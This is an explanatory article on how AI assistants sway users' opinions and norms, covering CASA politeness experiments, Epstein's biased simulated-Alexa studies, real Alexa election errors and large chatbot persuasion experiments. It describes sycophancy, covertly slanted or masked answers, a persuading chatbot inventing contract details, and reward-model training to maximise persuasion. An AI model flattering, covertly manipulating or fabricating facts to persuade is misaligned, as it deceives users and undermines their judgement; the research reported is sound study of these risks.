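# How everyday AI assistants influence users' opinions, behaviour and social norms

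## Assistants, influence and how influence is measured

An AI assistant is a product that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language, by voice or text. People speak to voice assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri, and usually hear one answer back. Chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, hold conversations that can last many turns. People ask assistants for facts, help with a letter, advice about a quarrel or suggestions for what to buy, and any of those answers can change what they think, do or consider normal.

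An assistant can influence users without anyone intending it to. A company might set up its assistant to favour a product or a party, but an answer can also lean one way because of the text the system learned from or the web page a search happened to return.

### How an assistant produces an answer

A voice assistant of the 2010s handled a question such as "Should I replace my gas boiler with a heat pump?" in stages. Software turned the speech into text, matched the text to a request type (such as a timer, a song, the weather or a factual question) and ran the routine that engineers had written for that type. For a factual question, the routine looked up a database entry or took a passage from a web page, and a synthetic voice read it out. An engineer could trace the answer to its source, and the next person to ask would usually hear the same words.

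A chatbot composes each answer afresh using a language model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. The model takes in the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the product has added. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Two people who ask about heat pumps may therefore get different reasons in a different order, and either can object and get a reply. Newer voice products often use a language model too, so the single answer they speak is also composed afresh.

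Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) explain in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* that developers have less control over what a generative agent says than over what a rule-based agent says. The developers of a rule-based agent determine what it says by writing its rules. A generative agent's output is probabilistic, so developers can only steer it by changing the information it is based on. Some of this information is embedded in the network through training. The rest is situated, meaning that the product supplies it during the conversation.

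Developers shape the embedded part when they choose the training text, and again in post-training, the training that follows once a model has learned to predict text. In a common form of post-training, people or other models rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the network to make highly rated kinds of answer more probable. This step shapes much of a chatbot's manner, including whether it recommends a heat pump or only lists the considerations, and how quickly it gives way when a user disagrees. If raters prefer answers that tell them they are right, the model can become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter users more than the facts warrant.

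The situated part is quicker to change. The developer gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, that users normally do not see. Adding one line, such as "mention government subsidies where relevant", could immediately change every new conversation about heat pumps. If the chatbot searches the web before it answers, the developer also decides which sites the search covers and how it ranks them. Many products store details from earlier conversations in a memory, so a user who once mentioned a tight budget gets an answer about running costs. The situated part also includes the interface, which may give one spoken answer or a row of links, suggest a next question, show a "buy" button, or use a warm voice with a human name.

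This difference in control also changed how researchers work. Experiments with robots long relied on the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden operator controls the machine and can give every participant the same scripted behaviour. Vonschallen and colleagues point out that with a language model, the experimenter shapes behaviour indirectly, by varying what the agent has to work with. If an experimenter instructs a chatbot to argue for heat pumps, no two participants read the same text. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the instruction, and finding out which arguments or which tone produced that effect takes further work.

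### How many people use them

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's announcement *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (21 October 2026). A week later, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, said the Gemini app had 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). This monthly count has risen by 350 million in a year, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon claims more than 400 million users over a year for its shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). That figure does not count people who talk to Alexa speakers.

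Weekly, monthly and yearly user counts cannot be added together to get a total, and many people use more than one product. User counts also don't measure what people talk about: someone who asks for a soup recipe counts the same as someone who argues about immigration. They do indicate how many people a single setting can affect. If a change to ChatGPT's instructions shifted the views of one weekly user in a thousand, it would affect 1.2 million people, and it could shift all their views in the same direction.

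### Persuasion, manipulation and norms

Several words for influence sound alike in everyday speech and have separate meanings in research.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Changing someone's attitude or behaviour by communication | A colleague describes her commute, and you decide to try the train |
| Manipulation | Influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement | A salesman says that one sofa is left while the storeroom is full of them |
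| Informational influence | Changing your view because you take another source as evidence of what is true | You think the shop shuts at six, a neighbour says eight, and you believe the neighbour |
| Normative influence | Changing your view or conduct to fit what others do or approve of | You stand to applaud a dull concert because the whole row has stood |
| Descriptive norm | A belief about what most people do | "Most people in this office eat lunch at their desks" |
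| Injunctive norm | A belief about what most people approve of | "Most people here think it rude to phone after ten at night" |

Descriptive and injunctive norms can conflict. A driver may believe that most people speed on a certain road and also that most people disapprove of it. An assistant can alter either belief without arguing for anything. For example, a user who asks how to split a restaurant bill and reads that "most couples take turns" has picked up a descriptive norm, whether or not it is accurate.

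Persuasion is covert when its aim is hidden from the user, as when a chatbot is instructed to favour one brand but presents its comparison as neutral. Vonschallen and colleagues discuss Friestad and Wright's Persuasion Knowledge Model, an older theory that helps explain why concealment matters. According to the model, people cope with attempts to persuade them by drawing on what they know about the persuader and the usual tactics. A voter discounts a party leaflet because the party's name is on it, but would not know to do so if the leaflet's aim were hidden.

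How a message persuades people also depends on how much thought they give it. The Elaboration Likelihood Model, one of the most widely used theories of persuasion, describes two routes. People take the central route, weighing the arguments, when they have the motivation and ability to do so. On the peripheral route they rely on surface cues, such as the number of arguments or the attractiveness of the speaker, and the resulting attitudes tend to be less stable. A rival theory, the Unimodel, treats arguments and cues as two kinds of evidence in a single reasoning process. Both theories can explain why one reader of a long chatbot answer checks its figures while another takes the number of figures as a sign of expertise.

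### Why people respond socially to machines

A chatbot's informational influence is easy to explain, since an encyclopaedia has the same kind of influence. Normative influence is harder to explain, because it seems to require that users care what a machine approves of. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University proposed that people do something close to this by applying social rules to computers without thinking about it, even though they know a computer has no feelings. This idea is called "computers are social actors".

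One of the founding experiments of CASA theory, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. Heyselaar (2023) describes the procedure in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. Each student read 20 facts about American culture on a computer, supposedly picked from a stock of 1,000 to suit what the student already knew, and then took a multiple-choice test of 12 questions. The computer showed every student a score of 8 correct answers, regardless of what they had put, and displayed praise for its own teaching. Finally, the students rated the session on a list of adjectives such as "friendly", "competent" and "useful". One group did this on the computer that had taught them, and another on an identical computer in the next room.

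The design relies on people's tendency to judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them about it than when a third party does. The Stanford team deliberately gave the software no face or voice, and it never used the word "I". Even so, students who answered on the teaching computer gave an average of 5.6 on the index of ratings, compared with 4.5 among those who answered in the next room. Answers given on the teaching computer also varied less, which the researchers read as a sign of white lies.

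Later experiments in this line of research came closer to measuring influence itself. Fogg and Nass reported in 1997 that people did more work for a computer that had helped them earlier. Moon had people exchange personal disclosures with a computer, then showed them a set of products on either the same computer or a different one. Those who stayed on the same computer were more likely to say they would buy the products.

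Byron Reeves and Nass explained such results by evolution. For nearly all of human history, only living creatures, mostly other people, gave off social signals, so the brain responds to those signals automatically. On this account, experience with computers should make no difference. Reeves and Nass said it made none, and that the response held for every group they had tested.

Heyselaar tested that prediction by repeating the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The average rating was 5.7 on both the teaching computer and the other one, and the answers varied about equally in both groups. Heyselaar's explanation is that sociable computers were a novelty in the early 1990s, when few people had used one. Earlier studies roughly fit this explanation. Researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to Alexa,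 but none to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. Heyselaar acknowledges that the replication has weak points. The computers were modern, and participants familiar with the cloud may have assumed that the two machines shared their data and so been equally polite to both.

Whether the effect holds for chatbots depends on what caused it. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts the failed replication but still expects social responses to chatbots, because the technology is still emerging and gives off richer social signals than a desktop computer could. If people respond socially because chatbots are new, the response should fade as chatbots become ordinary, as Heyselaar predicts. If they respond to the signals, it should last, because chatbots will go on apologising and asking how an interview went. *The impact of college students' social anxiety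 on human-machine trust* (2026) draws a third possibility from recent extensions of the theory, that with practice people may form separate habits for dealing with machines and stop applying the ones they use with one another. The evidence for chatbots does not yet clearly favour any of these accounts. Informational influence does not depend on any of them, since a user who regards a chatbot as a reference book can still believe what it says.

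### Units of measurement

An invented example illustrates the units used to measure influence. A city plans a tram line, and researchers recruit 1,000 residents. They randomly assign half to spend ten minutes with an assistant instructed to argue for the tram, and the other half to talk to it about cooking. Afterwards, everyone rates their support for the tram from 0 to 100 and says whether they would sign a petition for it.

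Average support is 56 in the tram group and 52 in the cooking group, an effect of 4 points on a 100-point scale. In the tram group, 33% would sign the petition, compared with 30% in the cooking group, an effect of 3 percentage points. A press release could call this a 10% increase, since 33 is a tenth more than 30. Both figures mean 15 extra signatures among 500 people.

Other studies use scales of 1 to 7, or count purchases, so researchers convert effects into standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how spread out the answers are: it is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. When answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one SD of the mean. Suppose that the SD of tram support is 20 points. Then

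effect in SD = (56 − 52) / 20 = 0.2.

A shift of 0.2 standard deviations would move a resident from the middle of the cooking group past about 8% of its members.

Two group averages will differ a little by chance. With 500 people in each group and an SD of 20, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.5 points either way, so the true effect of the tram conversation plausibly lies between 1.5 and 6.5 points. In the politeness experiments, the 1994 result was roughly 1.6 SD, which is huge for social psychology, but it came from only about twenty students, and small samples that yield a clear result tend to exaggerate it. Heyselaar's estimate was −0.03 SD, with a margin of about a third of an SD either way. That rules out an effect anywhere near the 1994 figure, though there could still be a slight politeness effect too small to detect with 132 people.

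Now suppose the researchers don't require anyone to use the tram assistant. They draw lots again, email 500 residents a link to it and send nothing to the other 500. Only 125 people open the link. If each of those 125 people's scores rises by 4 points and the others' scores stay the same, the average across all 500 rises by 1 point. This is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, whether or not they received it. Dividing it by the share who opened the link (1 / 0.25) gives the 4-point effect on those who opened it, provided that the email alone changed nobody's mind and that nobody in the other group used the assistant.

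### Survey experiments and field experiments

The ten-minute conversation is a survey experiment, in which researchers recruit people, assign them a conversation or a text, and ask about their views. The emailed link is a field experiment, in which people use a product largely as they choose. Both assign people to groups at random, which makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, so both can establish cause. Records of what people type into a chatbot, even millions of them, cannot establish cause on their own, because people who ask about trams may already have liked trams.

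A survey experiment measures how a conversation can affect the person who has it. The researchers pay participants to discuss a topic they didn't choose, and participants usually give their opinions minutes later, sometimes after guessing what the study is about. A field experiment measures how the availability of a product affects people who may never raise the topic at all. It can also record behaviour, such as purchases or hours of use, whereas a survey relies on what people say. But a field experiment needs many more participants. In the tram example, the field effect of 1 point is smaller than the margin of error of 2.5 points. Because precision grows only with the square root of the sample size, the researchers would need 16,000 residents to measure that effect as precisely, relative to its size, as 1,000 measured the 4-point effect. An experiment of that size on a widely used chatbot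 is easiest for the company that runs it.

### From the developer's settings to public opinion

Vonschallen and colleagues arrange their model as a sequence in which the information available to an agent shapes its behaviour, and its behaviour shapes the user's response. That sequence begins once a conversation is under way. To get from a developer's decision to a change in a whole population takes five links:

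1. what the developer sets, from post-training to the layout of the screen;
2. what the assistant then says, which may differ from what the developer wanted;
3. whom it reaches, meaning the people who use the product and raise the topic;
4. what changes in them: a belief, a choice, a habit of speech or an idea of what is normal;
5. whether the change lasts, and whether it spreads to people who never had the conversation.

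A loss at any step reduces the final effect. The tram conversation shifted opinion by 4 points among those who had it, which averages out to 1 point across everyone who got the email. If half of that wore off within a month, half a point would remain. Spread between residents adds to the effect. Residents who never opened the link may still hear the arguments from a neighbour who did, or notice tram posters in a few windows and conclude that most of the street is in favour.

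## Single answers from voice assistants

A person who asks a smart speaker "which candidate is stronger on terrorism?" hears one answer, perhaps two sentences long, and will hear a rival answer only by asking again in different words. A search engine returns a page of links for the same question. The order of the links favours those at the top, but the page also shows who published each one, and a reader who sees conflicting headlines can open both.

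Sources are also harder to judge by ear. Alexa often names the outlet behind an answer, but a listener can't glance at the page to see whether it belongs to a news agency or is an individual's newsletter. Some users may not notice the outlet at all. *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen* (The Washington Post, 2023) cites researchers at King's College London who suggest that people may think the information comes from the technology company itself, and find it more reliable for that reason. Spoken answers are also hard to check afterwards. The company may hold a log of the request, but a journalist has only the user's memory of the answer, unless someone recorded it.

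Written search has also moved toward single answers. In 2014 Google began placing a box with one short answer above its links, and by 2020 about 65% of searches ended without a click, up from 44% in 2016. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) cite these figures and ask how far single answers, on a screen or spoken, can change opinions and votes, an influence they call the answer bot effect.

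### Experiments with a simulated Alexa

In 2015, the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that people became more likely to choose a candidate after browsing search results ordered to favour that candidate, which they called the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein's later answer bot experiments use the same procedure. Participants read a short, neutral biography of each of two candidates, say whom they would vote for, use the rigged tool, and then state their choice again.

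For the experiment on spoken answers, the researchers recruited 1,138 eligible US voters through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The candidates were Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, who had run against each other in Australia's 2019 election. The participants were undecided, as the researchers wanted, because they knew little about either man. They rated their familiarity with each at about 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

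Participants picked questions from a list of ten, and "Dyslexa", a simulated Alexa on their screen, spoke the answers. Some had to ask one question, others four or six. The pro-Morrison and pro-Shorten groups heard nearly identical answers with the names swapped. For example, participants in the pro-Morrison group who asked about relations with the United States heard that Morrison wanted closer ties while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. The pro-Shorten group heard the reverse. In the control groups, the answers alternated between favouring Morrison and favouring Shorten.

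The researchers also tested a "mask" to hide the bias, by making the second answer favour the other candidate in two of the groups.

| Questions asked | Vote manipulation power | Shift on a scale from −5 to +5 | Shift in SD | Participants who reported bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8% | 1.09 | 0.42 | 4.9% |
| 4 | 59.5% | 2.42 | 0.93 | 23.5% |
| 4, with mask | 59.2% | 1.48 | 0.52 | 5.1% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 2.46 | 1.04 | 40.7% |
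| 6, with mask | 50.0% | 2.06 | 0.79 | 7.1% |

A single answer shifted participants' opinions, and more answers shifted them further. In the control groups, support for the candidates changed by 7% at most. The mask sharply reduced the share of participants who reported bias but left most of the effect in place. That share probably underestimates how many noticed the bias. To avoid a leading question, the researchers asked only whether anything had "bothered" participants, then looked for complaints of bias in the replies. This method would miss anyone who noticed the slant but didn't mind it.

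Noticing the slant did not reliably protect people either. Among participants who heard four unmasked answers, those who reported bias shifted much less than the rest, but among participants who heard six, they shifted about as much.

### Why the percentages are so large

Vote manipulation power, the measure that Epstein's group prefers, is the percentage increase in the number of people who choose the favoured candidate:

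vote manipulation power = (p′ − p) / p

Here p is the number of people who chose that candidate before the manipulation, and p′ is the number afterwards. If 50 people out of 100 choose Morrison beforehand and 67 choose him afterwards, the result is 17 / 50, or 34%, even though his support rose by only 17 percentage points. If support is evenly split at the start, the 43.8% for a single Dyslexa answer means about 22 extra votes per 100 people.

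Vote manipulation power also depends on a forced choice. A participant who moves from −1 to +1 on the opinion scale counts as a whole vote, although that is only a fifth of the scale's ten-point span. The average participant in the one-question group moved 1.09 points. The two measures can also disagree. With four questions, vote manipulation power was almost the same with the mask (59.2%) as without it (59.5%), while the shift on the opinion scale fell from 2.42 to 1.48 points. Small groups can produce extreme values, such as the 300% vote manipulation power among the eight people who reported bias in the masked four-question group, a figure Epstein and colleagues call questionable.

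*Watching the watchers* (Zweig, 2017) makes a related criticism of the 2015 search experiments. Their measure, vote manipulation power, adds candidate A's gains in the group that saw results favouring A to candidate B's gains in the group that saw results favouring B. A real search engine could favour only one of them. Zweig recalculated the most realistic of the experiments, which Epstein and Robertson ran in India just before an election with three well-known candidates. Vote manipulation power was 10.6%, but the favoured candidate gained only 2% to 4% of the participants in each group. Zweig still accepts that the order of results had an effect.

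### Repeated exposure

Repeated biased answers might move people much further than a single one. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, tested three rounds of exposure on simulated versions of Google, Twitter and Alexa. In the Alexa experiment, 477 Americans again asked about Morrison and Shorten, two questions at a time. In the biased groups, the answers favoured the same candidate in every round. Vote manipulation power was 72.1% after the first round, 91.2% after the second and 98.6% after the third. Opinions shifted by 2.08, 2.81 and 3.18 points on the rating scale, so each round added less than the one before.

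In May 2016 the researchers recruited Americans for the Google experiment who were undecided about how to vote in that year's presidential election and rated their familiarity with Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton at about 8 out of 10. After three rounds of biased search results, vote manipulation power was 22.6% and the shift on the opinion scale was 0.60 points.

That gap could come from the voters' knowledge or from the difference between search pages and speech. Comparing only search pages is better. In the 2022 work, one session with biased results moved people by 1.96 points when the results were about two little-known Australian politicians, and by 0.62 points, about a third as much, when they were about Trump and Clinton. The pages and participants differed, so the ratio is rough. If the effect of spoken answers shrank in the same proportion, a single answer about familiar candidates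 would shift opinion by about a third of a point on the ten-point span. Neither paper from Epstein's group reports a test of this.

### From the simulator to an election

The participants' ignorance helps explain why Dyslexa influenced them, as well as the size of the effect. They had read about 120 words on each man when Dyslexa told them, for example, that only one candidate had published a plan to help the homeless. Preferring that candidate was sensible because this was the only evidence they had, even though it was unreliable. Informational influence is strongest in these conditions because nothing competes with it, whereas a voter in a real campaign has a party, a record to judge and friends with opinions.

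Participants could also choose only from the researchers' list of questions, which left out abortion and other divisive subjects because an answer on those might have pushed people towards or away from a candidate, depending on their politics. Real voters ask about such subjects, and the same answer could then win a candidate some votes and lose others.

Participants also gave their views before and after hearing the answers within one session, so they may reasonably have assumed that they were supposed to update their preferences. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung raised this problem about the 2015 search experiments in The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (2015), though they were impressed that all 60 comparisons pointed the same way and did not dismiss the effect as noise. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show how long the shifts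 last.

The effect of spoken answers has little independent confirmation. The 2025 paper lists 13 full or partial replications of the search engine manipulation effect, about half of them by other researchers. For spoken answers, it cites only the group's own experiments from 2022.

Epstein's group responds to the charge of exaggeration by arguing that a brief experiment may understate the danger, because real users could meet the same slant hundreds of times before an election, and on several platforms. Campaigns spend heavily on undecided voters in the final weeks because those voters can settle a close race, and many voters know little about the candidates. The researchers say they chose a foreign election to see what biased content can do without interference from prior knowledge. They also point out that repetition increased the effect for Trump and Clinton as well as for the Australian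 candidates.

These are good reasons to take the effect seriously, but they don't supply the missing numbers. In the 2022 paper, the researchers imagine a US election with 150 million voters, of whom 10% are undecided and rely on computers for answers. Using the 39% vote manipulation power that they found for a biased answer box, they calculate

0.10 × 0.39 × 0.5 × 150 million = 2.9 million votes.

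Halving the 39% correctly converts it into votes gained. But the calculation also assumes that all of those undecided voters receive a biased answer, that all the answers favour the same candidate, and that the effect lasts until polling day. If only a tenth of them received one, and half of the effect wore off, the total would be about 146,000. The experiments did not measure these proportions, and nobody knows what they are.

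### Two errors on real devices

Alexa has twice given politically lopsided answers to real users. In October 2023 The Washington Post reported that Alexa, when asked about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election, said the election was "stolen by a massive amount of election fraud". Alexa cited Rumble, a video site popular with conservatives, as its source. It cited the newsletter service Substack for another answer. For a third, which said Trump had won Pennsylvania, it cited "an Alexa answers contributor", meaning a member of the public. Investigations had found no evidence of fraud.

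Alexa's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Users who asked who won in 2020 heard that Joe Biden did, with Reuters as the source. On the same subject, Google's speaker cited Trump's attorney general as saying the election was not stolen, and Siri offered a list of links. Amazon said the false answers were errors that Alexa had given "a small number of times", and that it fixed them quickly. It blocked the questions the newspaper had flagged, but some other wordings still produced claims of fraud. Two Democrats in Congress, Amy Klobuchar and Joseph Morelle, wrote to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, to express "serious concern", according to Benzinga's *Amazon Alexa Under Scrutiny As Democrats Write Letter To Jeff Bezos*.

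The second case angered Republicans. On 3 September 2024, a video spread on X of a woman asking Alexa why she should vote for Trump. Alexa declined to promote a candidate, but when she asked the same about Kamala Harris, it described Harris as "a strong candidate with a proven track record of accomplishments". A Trump spokesman called this election interference. In a letter to Amazon's chief executive the next day, Senator Lindsey Graham called the answers "exhibit A" for conservatives who believe that technology companies favour liberal causes (Graham, 2024).

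The Washington Post's *Amazon’s Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) describes internal documents that trace the Harris answer to Info LLM, software that Amazon had added the year before to make Alexa more accurate. Amazon told congressional staff at a briefing that its employees write manual overrides for sensitive questions, according to a source quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed*. They had written overrides for Trump and Biden, but not for Harris, who had entered the race in July. Amazon added one within two hours of the video's appearance, apologised at the briefing and later extended the overrides to all candidates.

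The briefing also gave a rare count of requests. In the 43 days before the video, users asked Alexa for reasons to vote for Trump about 14,000 times and for reasons to vote for Harris 225 times. Analysts had expected more than 75 million Americans to use Alexa each month that year, which makes about one request for every 5,000 users. If each of the 225 requests came from a different undecided voter, and the answer worked as well as a single answer from Dyslexa, Harris would have gained about 50 votes nationwide. The count excludes other political questions and people who tried it after seeing the video, but the video, with millions of views, reached far more people than the answer had. Neither case includes a measurement of the effect on votes, and the evidence points to error. Whether a developer could tilt answers on purpose is a separate question.

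### Voice assistants rebuilt on language models

Overrides suit Alexa+, the successor that Amazon built on a language model, less well than they suited the older Alexa, which mostly matched questions to prepared routines. Employees can block the wordings they foresee, but a model that composes its answers can still produce an endorsement when a user phrases the question differently. Info LLM was an early example of this problem. Alexa made fewer errors on political questions after Amazon added it, but then produced the Harris answer.

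Corrections can also have side effects. While Amazon was developing the new Alexa, some employees told Fortune (2024) that the assistant as a whole sometimes got worse when separate teams adjusted the model for their own purposes, such as music or home devices. The assistant is also harder to check from outside, because one recorded answer is weaker evidence of what the next user will hear.

Dyslexa used fixed scripts, so its results cannot show whether an assistant that can hold a conversation is more or less persuasive. A user can now ask for the case for the other candidate without starting again, which restores some of what a page of links offered. The assistant can also answer the user's objections, so a single answer may become an argument.

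## Persuasion in conversation

An assistant can respond to each doubt as the user raises it, whereas someone writing a leaflet has to guess which doubts readers have. Suppose a resident tells the tram assistant from the earlier example that the new line will cost too much. The model, which has instructions to argue for the tram, might agree that cost matters, then compare the tram with widening the road and name a city where ticket sales cover the running costs. If the resident objects that the council's last big project finished two years late, the model may concede the delay and describe penalties for lateness in the tram contract, whether or not the contract contains any. If the resident then asks about noise, the model can address that next.

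The chatbot also writes most of the conversation. In the US policy experiments reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), the median conversation lasted seven turns. In the first experiment, the typical participant wrote 68 words and the chatbot wrote 614.

### Conversations and fixed messages

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* in December 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, describes the largest test of such conversations. The researchers ran three survey experiments with UK adults, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes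 on average. The researchers measured the effect by comparing these participants' average final rating with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Their manuscript lists 76,977 participants, but an online summary of the published version lists 42,357. The larger figure probably counts people once for each time they took part.

Some participants read a 200-word argument instead of having a conversation. An argument written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the argument moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. Reading an argument therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

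The remaining third may not come from answering objections either. A seven-turn conversation usually contains far more than 200 words from the model, so participants who talked to it also read more arguments. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a US study, found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

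Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with fixed messages that campaigns use. After a conversation with a chatbot, the share of participants who favoured cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants was 20.3 percentage points higher than in a placebo group. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. On the minimum wage, chatbots arguing against an increase moved 13.6% of participants, compared with an estimated 5.9% for a video the team had tested earlier. These figures measure how many people switched sides, so they can't be compared directly with the UK figures, which are points on a scale. Participants also spent longer with the chatbot than with the video, and a campaign would lose some of the chatbot's advantage if it had to persuade busy voters to spend that extra time.

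### What makes one model more persuasive than another

In the UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the user.

| What changed | Comparison | Gain, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.6 |
| The developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
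| Post-training for persuasion, open models | Picking the reply with the highest predicted effect | 2.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, developers' finished models | The same method | 0.6 |
| Prompt | "Use facts and evidence" instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | Information about the user instead of none | 0.4 |

To isolate the effect of model size, the researchers gave the same training in general conversation to a set of open models, which anyone can download and retrain. Larger models in this set were reliably more persuasive. Size made no reliable difference among finished models from companies such as OpenAI and xAI, which post-train their models in different, unpublished ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok 3, although both are probably much larger.

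The team tried two ways of training models to persuade. In the first, models learned to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which barely made them more persuasive. The second used a reward model, a separate network trained on 56,283 further conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With the reward model, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build an effective persuader without any AI company's permission.

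Personalisation had less effect than the alarm about "microtargeting" would suggest. The researchers gave some models the user's starting opinion and reasons, and trained others on age, gender, party and similar details as well, but no method added more than one point. Models without this information could still respond to what the user typed, so the experiment measured what a profile adds to a conversation that already adapts. A profile might add more to a fixed advertisement, which cannot adapt to the user's replies.

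The prompts drew on well-known theories of persuasion. They included instructions to tell stories, to recast the issue in terms of the user's moral values, and to imitate deep canvassing, in which a campaigner asks about people's experiences and listens without judging. The most effective prompt was an instruction to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

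The number of checkable claims in each conversation helps explain the pattern. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect between conditions. However, the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own. A prompt that asks for evidence also changes the tone, length and kind of argument, any of which could contribute.

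Chen and colleagues used the same facts-and-evidence prompt on models that were new in 2025 and found no overall benefit. The prompt raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten tactics. Numbers and named sources had no clear association with opinion change, while urging the user to do something, such as phone a state representative, had the strongest association. The causation could run the other way, since a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone whose opinion is already changing.

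Across both prompts, Claude models persuaded the most people and Grok 4 generally the fewest, with GPT and Gemini models in between. On the minimum wage, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 16.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for Grok 4. Developers may not have intended these differences, and the usual tests of mathematics or coding would not reveal them.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training, prompt and personal information. The combination would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for the average condition in the experiments. Among people who disagreed at the start, it would move opinion by 26.1 points, compared with 15.2.

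### Three elections

Opinions about a presidential candidate ought to be harder to change than opinions about one of 707 policies, many of which people have rarely considered. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested this in a *Nature* paper, also published in December 2025, using chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an upcoming election. According to The Spokesman-Review, the chatbot brought up Kamala Harris's track record in one conversation with a Trump supporter about trust.

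About two months before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 people took part in an experiment with chatbots that favoured either Harris or Trump. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* instead attributes the larger shift to the pro-Trump chatbot and gives the smaller one as 2.3 points. These shifts are large for a presidential campaign. Waldron puts the 3.9 points at roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

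The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland, which held elections in 2025. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Roughly one in ten participants there switched their stated vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States, Rand told AFP in The Star's *Studies* (2025). He added that saying you intend to vote for someone is not the same as voting for them.

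Most Americans had held opinions about Trump for years, and this familiarity may explain part of the gap, as it may in Epstein's search experiments. But the three electorates also differ in how divided they are and how many parties they can choose from, and the experiments cannot separate these explanations.

Facts mattered in the elections too. The chatbot became far less persuasive when Lin's team barred it from using them. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation generally, so the drop in persuasiveness could overstate how much the facts contributed.

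### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots persuade better than skilled people, which the results above do not show. Its four experiments compared models with people across 18,978 text conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants were not told whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The first three experiments covered ten UK policy positions, and a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

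| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters, coached | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

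The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten topics themselves and competed for a top prize of £1,000, as well as a bonus for each conversation. The coaching tool let them question the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Coaching led them to make about 54% more checkable claims, but any improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Of the 275 people in these first two experiments, the most persuasive had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with the AI's 13.9.

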